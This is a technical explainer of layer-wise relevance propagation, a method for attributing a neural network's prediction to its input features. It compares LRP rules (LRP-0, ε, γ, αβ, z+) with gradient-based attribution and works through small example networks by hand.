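# Layer-wise relevance propagation: explaining a neural network's output by passing it back through the layers

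## Explaining one prediction of a neural network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as the score for "cat" on a particular photograph. It divides that score among the parts of the input, giving each pixel or word a signed share called its relevance. Relevance is positive if the pixel or word raised the score and negative if it lowered it. LRP calculates these shares by working backwards through the network one layer at a time, hence the name. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. It can be applied to a trained network without retraining, and the results for images are usually displayed as a heatmap.

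### What a network computes

A neural network computes its output through many small arithmetic steps in successive layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit has one value, its activation, for a given input. In the input layer, the activations are the data, such as the brightness of each pixel. A unit in a later layer multiplies each activation it receives by a weight, a number specific to that connection, and adds up the products. It then adds a bias, a number specific to the unit. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input.

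The unit finally passes its sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice, above all in image networks, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In symbols, unit j has the activation

aⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ),

where i runs over the units of the layer before, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and bⱼ is the bias. The product aᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. Suppose that a unit receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 3 and −4, and has a bias of −1. The contributions are 6 and −4, the sum is 1, and so is the activation. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls to −3, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the unit adds nothing to any later unit.

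The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each class and no ReLU. Its raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. An explanation of a class normally starts from its logit rather than its probability. The probability of "cat" can rise merely because the logit for "dog" has fallen, so part of an explanation of that probability would concern dogs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of explanation methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the output of a multi-class model as the logit of the class being explained. Bach and colleagues also left out the softmax when they explained a classifier of handwritten digits.

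Each step in a neural network's computation is easy to understand, but the number of steps makes a prediction hard to explain. VGG-16, a well-known image network with 16 layers, has 138 million weights and performs about 15.5 billion multiply-and-add operations to classify one small photograph.

### The linear case

LRP is an answer to the question of how much each input feature contributed to this output, for this input. For a model without hidden layers (layers between input and output) the answer is short. A linear model computes

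f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

so feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ, and one can take that product as its relevance, Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ.

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give three reasons to prefer these scores to other explanations. First, the scores add up to the output, apart from the bias, which doesn't come from any feature. Second, they depend on the input as well as the model, so the same feature can matter for one input and not for another. Third, their signs are meaningful. For example, in a classifier that separates city scenes from everything else, cars and buildings should receive positive scores, and trees and wild animals should receive negative ones.

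Requiring the scores to add up to the output is a weak constraint, because a number can be divided into parts in infinitely many ways and the choice of division still has to be justified. Bach and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately bad rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions. With contributions of 6 and −4 and no bias, the output is 2, and the rule assigns 1.2 to the first feature and 0.8 to the second. These scores add up to 2, but the second feature now appears to have supported the output, when its contribution lowered the output by 4.

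### Contribution and sensitivity

Before LRP, several groups explained classifiers by their sensitivity, meaning how fast the output changes when an input feature changes slightly. This is the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, and the derivatives for all features form the gradient. In a linear model the derivative is the weight wᵢ (some papers report |wᵢ| or its square). It does not depend on the feature's value xᵢ, so every input gets the same explanation.

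Sensitivity and contribution can rank features in opposite order. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Sensitivity is the right measure for deciding where to invest next. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so anyone with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment. Contribution is the right measure for explaining where the predicted capital comes from. If the person holds 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which the first contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000.

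The same difference appears with photographs. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) compared a sensitivity map and an LRP map for an image of a scooter. The sensitivity map highlighted the empty street, which is hardly evidence of a scooter. They explain that adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score. The LRP map highlighted the scooter-like structures in the picture. A sensitivity map can thus reflect features that a picture lacks. At least in a linear model where xᵢ = 0 means that a feature is absent, the products wᵢxᵢ cannot do this, because an absent feature contributes zero however large its weight.

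One can bring the input value back in by multiplying each derivative by it. The result, gradient × input, equals wᵢxᵢ exactly in a linear model. In a nonlinear one it rests on an approximation,

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

which treats the function as if it were a straight slope all the way from an input of zeros to the actual input. The scores therefore carry a silent comparison with the all-zero input. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that zero is a natural reference in images, where near-zero pixels are often uninformative background. In data that someone has centred on the average, zero means "average", and a feature near its average gets a score near zero.

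Higgs and colleagues also measured how far the two kinds of score diverge in a trained network. They trained a small ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos defined by three equations, and computed scores at 500 states of the system. Signed sensitivities had almost no correlation with the scores from gradient × input and three versions of LRP (between −0.08 and 0.02). When they ignored the signs, the correlation was at most 0.35. This is probably partly because the inputs were centred on zero, so multiplying a derivative by the input reverses its sign about half the time. The signs should match more closely when the inputs are pixel values that are never negative.

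### Why a deep network resists the same treatment

Gradient × input applies the linear method to any network and takes little compute. It fails in several ways, all because it treats a nonlinear function as if its slope were constant.

The simplest problem with using gradients to explain a prediction is that a zero derivative shows only that the function is flat at that point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the one-unit example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives the feature no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a ReLU unit with a summed input of −2 has a slope of zero, but a change of input that raised the sum above zero would switch it on.

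Products of features cause a different error. For f(x, y) = xy with x = 3 and y = 2, the output is 6. The derivative is 2 with respect to x and 3 with respect to y, so gradient × input assigns 6 to each feature, for a total of 12, twice the output. This happens because the two features affect the output only jointly, which a single slope can't capture.

A problem specific to deep networks is that the gradient varies erratically from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built ReLU networks that map one number to another, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

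Their explanation uses the paths that connect a unit to the output. In a ReLU network, a path is active if every unit along it is active, and the gradient is the sum over active paths of the product of each path's weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half of the units in a layer and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. So half of the units active for one input are also active for the other. Over L layers, the two inputs share only a fraction 1/2ᴸ of their active paths, and the correlation between their gradients also falls to 1/2ᴸ. For 24 layers, this is less than one ten-millionth.

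The theorem concerns untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. With these and batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of the activations, the correlation falls only about as fast as 1/√L. The theory still predicts a correlation of 0.7 for one such network of 100 layers. Shattered gradients are therefore a sound reason to distrust raw gradients in plain deep networks, but a weaker one in networks with skip connections.

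*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence from trained networks. The researchers trained image classifiers that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero, repeating the training from ten random starts for each set of images. On average, the gradient maps grew grainier as the bend approached that of the true ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues take the grain as a sign that ReLU networks really do depend on very fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels, rather than as a defect of the gradient. They count LRP among the methods that produce a smoother picture by explaining an altered version of the network. If they are right, a clean heatmap may be easier to read but less faithful to the network.

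In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input scores add up exactly to the output, as they do in a linear model. The individual scores can still be noisy. Samek, Arras and colleagues attribute spurious negative scores to the distance between the actual input and the near-zero reference.

### The 2015 proposal and its neighbours

Bach and colleagues also had a geometrical objection to gradients. They considered classifiers whose output is positive when an object is present and negative when it is absent, so zero means the greatest uncertainty. They wanted to know which pixels had moved the output away from zero. The gradient at the input gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, but that direction doesn't necessarily point towards the nearest input with an output of zero, and the size of the gradient has no direct relation to the size of the output.

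They proposed replacing the single slope with a division of the output in stages, with each layer passing its relevance to the layer before it. They worked this out for two families of image classifier, neural networks and kernel machines. A kernel machine scores an image by comparing it with stored training examples. The ones they used compared "bag of words" features, which summarize how the small patches of an image match a fixed visual vocabulary. Kernel machines of this kind were still strong competitors to neural networks in 2015. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short account from Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute where part of the original team worked, lists later extensions to recurrent networks, one-class support vector machines and k-means clustering.

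Two other families of methods explain a prediction using only the network's inputs and outputs. Perturbation methods cover or alter part of the input, run the network again and record how much the output changes. This measures the effect of the alteration directly, but can take hours for a single image. Surrogate methods run the network on many altered copies of the input and fit a simple model to the results, then use that model's coefficients as the explanation. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

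LRP requires access to every weight and activation, but it takes only about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε, one of the standard LRP rules, gives the same scores as gradient × input when all the nonlinear functions in the network are ReLUs and the rule's small stabilising term is negligible. Samek, Arras and colleagues' claim that propagation methods do not suffer from shattered gradients therefore cannot be true of every version of LRP. In a ReLU network, any advantage over the gradient has to come from a different rule for dividing relevance within a layer.

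## How relevance is passed back from layer to layer

At each step backwards through the network, LRP takes the relevance of every unit in one layer and divides it among the units that fed into it from the layer below. The basic rule, LRP-0, makes the division proportional to the contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σₗ zₗₖ) · Rₖ, where zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ.

Here k is a unit whose relevance Rₖ LRP has already computed, and j is a unit in the layer below. The contribution of j to k is zⱼₖ, the activation aⱼ times the connecting weight wⱼₖ. The sum in the denominator runs over every unit l that feeds k, so the fraction is j's share of k's total input. Since j usually feeds many units, the outer sum adds up the relevance j receives from all of them.

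The formula does not include the function that turns a unit's sum into its activation. A ReLU affects the result only through the activations. If a unit's activation is zero, the unit contributes nothing to the layer above and gets no relevance back. Bach and colleagues point out that the rule therefore needs no derivatives and works even with activation functions that have jumps.

### Conservation

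For any one unit k, the fractions add up to 1, so the units below it receive exactly Rₖ between them. Adding this up over a whole layer gives

Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ,

and repeating it down to the input shows that the scores of the input features sum to the starting value. This is conservation. Bach and colleagues first state it for whole layers and then adopt a stricter version, in which each unit separately passes on what it has. The stricter version rules out some odd divisions. A rule that only kept the layer totals right could take relevance from a unit that looks at the left half of a picture and give it to pixels on the right.

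Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints rather than by one formula, so other rules also count as LRP. These include LRP-αβ, from the same paper, and the later LRP-γ. They also suggest a further constraint that if a unit's sum and relevance are both positive, a larger positive contribution must not receive a smaller share of that relevance. LRP-0 satisfies this constraint too.

### A network small enough to check by hand

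Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the hidden activations are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the output is y = 5.

The output received a contribution of 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂. Its relevance is 5, the same as the sum of the contributions, so h₁ gets a relevance of 6 and h₂ gets −1.

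In the next step, h₁ has a relevance of 6 to divide. It received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 4. h₂ has −1 to divide and received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1. So x₁ gets −2 and x₂ gets 1, which is positive because x₂ reduced the activation of a unit that lowers the output. In total, x₁ has a relevance of 2 − 2 = 0 and x₂ has 4 + 1 = 5. The relevance in every layer sums to 5.

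The network uses x₁, but the score for x₁ is zero because x₁ raises the output by 2 through h₁ and lowers it by 2 through h₂. If x₁ rises to 1.5, the hidden activations become 3.5 and 2, and y is still 5. But if x₁ falls to 0, h₂ switches off and y drops to 4. LRP-0 treats the set of active units as fixed, so its score for x₁ does not reflect this drop.

### Choosing what to explain

The usual starting value is the logit of the predicted class, with zero for all other classes. When a prediction is wrong, Samek and colleagues suggest starting from the correct class instead, to find the features that supported that class.

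Either choice explains the support for one class without comparing it with other classes. In Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), a guide to implementing LRP, VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a castle. The logits are 11.03 for "castle", 9.52 for "church" and 9.40 for "monastery". Towers and stone walls probably raised all three, so an explanation of the castle logit may reveal little about why the network scored "castle" above "church". *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) similarly argues that LRP can assign relevance to the wrong regions because it considers only the target class.

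One remedy is to explain the difference between two logits. Suppose that the small network has a second class with the logit y′ = h₁ + h₂ = 4, which LRP-0 divides into 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The difference is y − y′ = h₁ − 2h₂ = 1, and LRP-0 divides it into −3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which are the scores for y minus the scores for y′. So x₁ favours the second class over the first, although its score is 0 when y is explained alone.

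In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) compare a class with all the others at once. They take each unit's last-layer weight for that class and subtract the unit's average weight over all classes. A unit that raises all logits equally doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and after the subtraction it also gets no relevance.

The size of the starting value affects only the scale of the scores, since doubling it doubles every score. The software described in Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* starts from 1 instead of the logit, so the two inputs in the example would score 0 and 1 rather than 0 and 5. The choice matters more when the logit is negative, because starting from 1 then reverses the sign of every score and the colours of the heatmap.

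### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

Both hidden units in the example are active, so one can write out the output without the ReLUs:

y = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 2.5x₂.

The derivatives are 0 and 2.5. Multiplying them by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives 0 and 5, the same scores as LRP-0.

This holds for every ReLU network without biases. We can prove it by showing that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ for every unit in every layer, where gⱼ is the derivative of the output y with respect to the activation aⱼ.

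The claim is true of the output unit, whose relevance is y and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it is true of some layer, so that Rₖ = aₖgₖ for each unit k in it. If k is active, its activation aₖ equals the sum of its contributions, which is also the denominator in LRP-0. Dividing Rₖ by that sum leaves gₖ. If k is inactive, Rₖ is zero and k passes nothing on. So for a unit j in the layer below,

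Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ, summing over the active units k.

This sum equals gⱼ by the chain rule, because a small change in aⱼ changes each active unit k at the rate wⱼₖ and does not affect the inactive ones. So Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, and the claim also holds for the layer below. Repeating the argument down to the input, where the activations are the features, gives xⱼ · ∂y/∂xⱼ. The proof ignores the case where a sum is exactly zero.

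Shrikumar and colleagues published a version of this argument a year after LRP appeared. They followed relevance through two successive layers and noticed that the middle unit's activation cancels, because it is the denominator of one fraction and part of the numerator of the next. All the denominators in LRP-0 therefore cancel in this way except the last, which cancels with the starting value.

The two methods give different results with other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues showed that where the gradient contains the slope of an activation function f at the sum z, LRP contains the ratio f(z)/z. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For the S-shaped function tanh at z = 2, the slope is only 0.07 but the ratio is 0.48, so LRP still gives credit to a unit whose activation has levelled off. This is an advantage over the gradient, but it depends on f(0) being zero. The sigmoid is 0.5 at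 z = 0, so its ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues compared four activation functions in networks trained on handwritten digits. LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps for the sigmoid and for softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0. They suspect that these very large ratios are the reason.

### Where the biases go

Real networks have biases, which are part of a unit's sum but don't come from any unit below. Suppose h₂ in the example has a bias of 1. Its activation rises from 1 to 2, the output falls from 5 to 4, and the relevances of the hidden units become 6 and −2.

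If the denominator includes the bias, it equals 2 for h₂, with contributions of 2 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and 1 from the bias. The relevance of −2 at h₂ then splits into shares of −2, 1 and −1, respectively. Adding the 2 and 4 from h₁ again gives the inputs 0 and 5, which sum to 5, although the output is only 4. In the general formula from Bach and colleagues, the inputs of unit k receive Rₖ(1 − bₖ/zₖ) in total, where zₖ is the whole sum including the bias bₖ. Depending on the signs, a bias can absorb relevance or add some.

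One way to account for the gap is to treat the bias as an extra unit in the layer below, with an activation of 1 and a weight of bₖ, as Samek and colleagues do. The total is then correct, since 0 + 5 − 1 = 4. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved the matching result for gradients in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. In any ReLU network, the output equals the sum of each input times the output's derivative with respect to that input, plus the same sum over the biases.

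Their result also explains why gradient × input gives the feature no credit at x = 2 for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The ReLU is off at that point, so the whole output comes from the constant 1, which is a bias. In practical networks, too, the biases' share of the output can be sizeable. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the constants inside batch normalisation are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

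The other way is to divide the bias's relevance among the inputs. Bach and colleagues allow this where needed, and in their linear example they give every feature an equal share. The relevance can also be divided proportionally by leaving the bias out of the denominator. The results for the example are as follows.

| Treatment of the bias | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entry | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
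| Shared equally | −0.5 | 4.5 | – | 4 |
| Shared in proportion | −2 | 6 | – | 4 |

The same input to the same network thus gets a score of 0, −0.5 or −2, depending on how the bias is treated. Giving the bias a separate entry seems the easiest to defend, because the bias would have been there whatever the features were. Both Julia-XAI and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes another software implementation, include the bias in the denominator, so the feature scores from such software can't be expected to add up to the logit.

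### Small denominators and LRP-ε

Bach and colleagues saw a drawback in dividing by a unit's sum, which can be close to zero. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, the sum is 0.1, and LRP-0 passes on 100 and −99. As the sum approaches zero, these numbers grow without limit.

In a ReLU network, the danger is smaller than this suggests. By the proof above, a unit's relevance is its activation times a derivative, so it shrinks along with the sum. If the derivative is 1, the unit has a relevance of 0.1 rather than 1, and it passes on 10 and −9.9. These scores are large for a unit that hardly affects the output, and they look like noise in a heatmap, but they don't grow without limit as the sum approaches zero.

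The protection disappears if the denominator leaves out the bias. Consider a unit with contributions of 3 and −2.9, a bias of 1 and a derivative of 1. Its activation and relevance are both 1.1. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −2.9. Without it, the denominator is 0.1 and the inputs receive 33 and −31.9.

LRP-ε adds a small positive number ε, the stabiliser, to the size of the denominator:

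Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ.

Here zₖ is the unit's whole sum, and sign(zₖ) is −1 if the sum is negative and 1 otherwise, so the stabiliser always moves the denominator away from zero. Some descriptions add ε whatever the sign of the sum. The two versions give the same result for hidden ReLU units, because a unit with a negative sum has no relevance to pass on, but they differ for an output with a negative logit.

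A unit without a bias now passes on only the fraction |zₖ| / (|zₖ| + ε) of its relevance, and the stabiliser absorbs the rest. With ε = 1, a unit with a sum of 99 passes on 99%, one with a sum of 1 passes on half, and one with a sum of 0.1 passes on 9%. A sum can be small because every contribution is weak or because strong contributions cancel, and LRP-ε passes on the same fraction in both cases. The unit that passed on 10 and −9.9 under LRP-0 now passes on 0.91 and −0.90.

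In the two-input network without biases, setting ε = 1 raises the denominator at the output from 5 to 6, so h₁ gets 5 and h₂ gets −0.83. At h₁ the denominator is 4, so x₁ gets 1.25 and x₂ gets 2.5. At h₂ the denominator is 2, so x₁ gets −0.83 and x₂ gets 0.42. The final scores are about 0.42 for x₁ and 2.92 for x₂. They sum to 3.33, so the stabiliser has absorbed about 1.67 of the original 5.

The score of x₁ has gone from 0 to 0.42, so the scores have not merely shrunk. The two effects of x₁ no longer cancel, because h₁ passes on three quarters of its relevance and h₂ only half. LRP-ε in a ReLU network is therefore gradient × input with the contribution of each route from input to output scaled down, most heavily for routes through units with small sums. The reduction vanishes as ε approaches zero, the case that Ancona and colleagues' proof covers.

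In practice ε is often far from negligible. Montavon sets it relative to the typical size (the root mean square) of the sums in a layer, using a tenth of that size in one layer of a digit classifier and a quarter in the middle layers of VGG-16. In the hidden layer of the example, a quarter would be about 0.56. At such values the stabiliser works as a filter. You cannot tell from the formula whether it removes noise or something the network uses, because a unit whose inputs nearly cancel can still have a large effect through a large weight in a later layer.

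### Relative LRP

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) propose removing the division. They report that LRP-0 gave disappointing results on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network with skip connections, repeated division by small values made LRP-ε overflow, producing numbers too large for the computer to represent. Only an ε above 1 prevented this, and the resulting scores were poor. Their definition of LRP-0 leaves the bias out of the denominator, which may explain some of these problems.

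Their rule, Relative LRP, multiplies where LRP-0 divides. For a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from all n units of the layer below, it is

Rⱼ = (1/n) · Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖRₖ.

The only division is by n, which is never small, and there is no ε to choose. In the two-input network, h₁ gets ½ · 6 · 5 = 15 and h₂ gets ½ · (−1) · 5 = −2.5. The inputs then get 5 and 16.25.

These scores sum to 21.25 rather than 5. Nyiri and Gibaru describe this as conservation up to a factor that is the same for all inputs. This property is very weak, because any scores with a nonzero total can be rescaled to match the output. The factor also varies inside the network, where h₁ passes on 1.5 times its relevance and h₂ passes on half. A hidden unit's activation cancels in LRP-0 but stays in the product here, so routes through strongly active units have a larger effect on the scores. This is why x₁,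 whose positive effect runs through the more active unit, no longer scores zero.

To test Relative LRP, Nyiri and Gibaru took a network that distinguishes cats from dogs and set all but the highest-scoring input values to zero. With 15% of the values left, the network classified 81% of the images correctly, compared with 62% for the best of the other LRP rules. They compared it with single rules at fixed settings, not with the combinations of rules that are common for such networks. The result is evidence that Relative LRP ranks inputs usefully, but the ranking could be good even if the scores are not sensible shares of the output. The method also needs an exception for skip connections, where it rescales the relevance of the two branches before adding them, which reintroduces division by a sum that could be small.

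### The algorithm

A program for LRP first runs the network on the input and stores the activations of every layer. It sets the relevance of the chosen output to its logit and that of all other outputs to zero. Then it goes through the layers from last to first and repeats four steps, which Montavon sets out in code:

1. Forward pass: compute the sum of each upper unit, zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ, and add the stabiliser if the rule is LRP-ε.
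2. Divide: compute sₖ = Rₖ / zₖ for each upper unit.
3. Backward pass: compute cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖsₖ for each lower unit.
4. Multiply: the relevance of each lower unit is Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ.

For the last layer of the example, step 1 gives z = 5 and step 2 gives s = 1. Step 3 gives c = (2, −1), the weights of the output unit, and step 4 gives the relevances 6 and −1. For the first layer, z = (3, 1) and s = (2, −1). Step 3 gives c₁ = 1 · 2 + 2 · (−1) = 0 and c₂ = 1 · 2 + (−0.5) · (−1) = 2.5. Step 4 multiplies these by the inputs to give the relevances 0 and 5. The values of c are the derivatives of y, as expected from the proof.

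Only step 3 is awkward to program. In a convolutional layer, where each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and many units share the same weights, the full table of weights would be enormous and mostly zeros. But the weights are also the derivatives of the sums zₖ with respect to the activations aⱼ. The program can therefore compute c as the gradient of Σₖ zₖsₖ with respect to the activations, holding every sₖ constant and using the automatic differentiation built into any neural network library. The same few lines of code work for fully connected, convolutional and average-pooling layers, and a programmer can switch to many of the other LRP rules by changing the weights or the stabiliser in step 1.

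## Different rules for different layers of an image network

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient × input, so its heatmaps are just as noisy when the network is deep. But Bach and colleagues' constraints allow other ways to divide relevance, and a user can apply different rules to different layers. Most of the rules for image networks differ from LRP-0 in how they treat contributions that lowered a unit's sum.

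Such contributions inflate the shares of all the others, especially in a unit whose contributions nearly cancel. This can happen again in the next layer down, so the heatmap ends up with large positive and negative scores side by side.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

LRP-γ enlarges the positive weights before it divides the relevance:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / (Σₗ aₗ(wₗₖ + γwₗₖ⁺)) · Rₖ.

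Here wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The user chooses γ, which is zero or more. With γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0, and with γ = 1 every positive weight counts double.

LRP-αβ divides relevance separately over the positive contributions zⱼₖ⁺ and the negative contributions zⱼₖ⁻:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / Σₗ zₗₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / Σₗ zₗₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1.

Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, because a negative number divided by a negative sum is positive. The inputs that raised the unit's sum therefore share αRₖ, and those that lowered it share −βRₖ. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions drop out, which leaves the z+ rule:

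Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ⁺ / Σₗ zₗₖ⁺) · Rₖ.

LRP-γ turns into the z+ rule as γ grows towards infinity, provided that no activation is negative.

The flat rule ignores activations and weights altogether. It divides the relevance of unit k equally over its nₖ inputs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ / nₖ, summing over the units k that j feeds.

For a unit with contributions of 10 and −9.9 and a relevance of 1, the rules that use contributions give these results:

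| Rule | Input contributing 10 | Input contributing −9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 100 | −99 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 4.81 | −3.81 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 100 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| z+ rule | 1 | 0 |

For this unit, LRP-γ with γ = 1 and LRP-αβ with α = 2 give similar results, but they differ when the negative contribution is weak. If it is −0.1 instead of −9.9, LRP-γ gives the two inputs 1.005 and −0.005, but LRP-αβ still gives them 2 and −1. LRP-αβ therefore gives an input that hardly affected the unit half as much relevance, with the opposite sign, as the input that determined almost all of its output.

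### The rules on the example network

The network from the previous section has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), and its output is y = 2h₁ − h₂. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, this gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and y = 5.

With γ = 1, LRP-γ doubles the positive contributions. At the output, the contribution of h₁ rises from 6 to 12 and that of h₂ stays at −1, so the denominator is 11. h₁ gets 5 · 12/11 = 5.45 and h₂ gets −0.45. At h₁, both contributions double, so x₁ and x₂ still get one third and two thirds of its relevance, or 1.82 and 3.64. At h₂, the contributions become 4 and −1, so x₁ gets 4/3 of −0.45, or −0.61, and x₂ gets −1/3 of it, or 0.15. In total, x₁ has a relevance of 1.21 and x₂ has 3.79.

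Under the z+ rule, h₂ gets no relevance because it lowered the output, and h₁ gets all 5. Of that 5, x₁ receives 1.67 and x₂ receives 3.33.

LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 produces input scores that sum to 15, although the output is 5. At the output, h₁ receives 10 and h₂ receives −5. Because h₁ has no negative contributions, nothing can receive the −β part of its relevance, and it passes on 2 · 10 = 20, twice what it received. h₂ passes on −10 to x₁ and 5 to x₂. The final scores are −3.33 for x₁ and 18.33 for x₂. The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only for units that have both positive and negative contributions. A program can avoid the doubling by switching to α = 1 for units that don't have both.

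One can compare these scores with what happens when an input is removed, that is, set to zero.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| z+ rule | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | −3.33 | 18.33 | 15 |
| Drop in y when the input is removed | 1 | 5 | 6 |

LRP-γ comes much closer than LRP-0 to the drop for x₁, but does worse on x₂. No rule that conserves relevance could match both drops, because they sum to 6.

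The comparison also depends on the network. If one sign is changed so that h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂), the output becomes 3 and stays at 3 when x₁ is removed. LRP-0 correctly gives x₁ a score of 0, while LRP-γ gives it 0.67 and the z+ rule gives it 1. A toy network is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it can't show which rule suits a network with millions of weights.

### The usual composite, from output to input

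A composite assigns different rules to different layers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the pattern of rules that had become common for image networks. These networks usually begin with convolutional layers and end with a few dense (fully connected) ones. VGG-16, for example, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense ones.

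The composite uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers near the output. Samek and colleagues reserve LRP-0 for the very top of the network because it follows the function and its gradient closely, which is safe only where the function is simple. They found that LRP-ε works well in the dense layers and the topmost convolutional layers, where it removes the relevance of units whose inputs nearly cancel.

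There is also a reason to avoid the z+ rule and LRP-αβ near the output. The units just below the output mostly represent features that several classes use, and the sign and size of the last weights separate one class from another. In the example network, suppose again that a second class has the logit y′ = h₁ + h₂ = 4. LRP-0 gives h₂ a relevance of −1 for the first class and 1 for the second. With the z+ rule in the layer below, the inputs get 1 and 4 for the first class, and 2 and 2 for the second. If the z+ rule is used at the output too, the first class's scores become 1.67 and 3.33, closer to the even split of the second. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observe the same tendency in real networks, where using LRP-αβ in every layer highlights much the same features whichever class is being explained. Later work proved that rules which pass on only positive relevance lose class information with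 depth.

The example also shows that a composite can produce negative scores even if the z+ rule handles all the lower layers. The z+ rule creates no negative relevance, but it passes on any that it receives from the layer above. For the first class, x₁ receives 2 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, for a total of 1.

LRP-αβ can also give scores the wrong sign at the output when a logit is negative. Suppose that contributions of 2 and −3 give a logit of −1. LRP-0 returns 2 and −3, which have the correct signs. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 gives −2 to the input that raised the logit and 1 to the input that lowered it. Every score in earlier layers then has the wrong sign as well.

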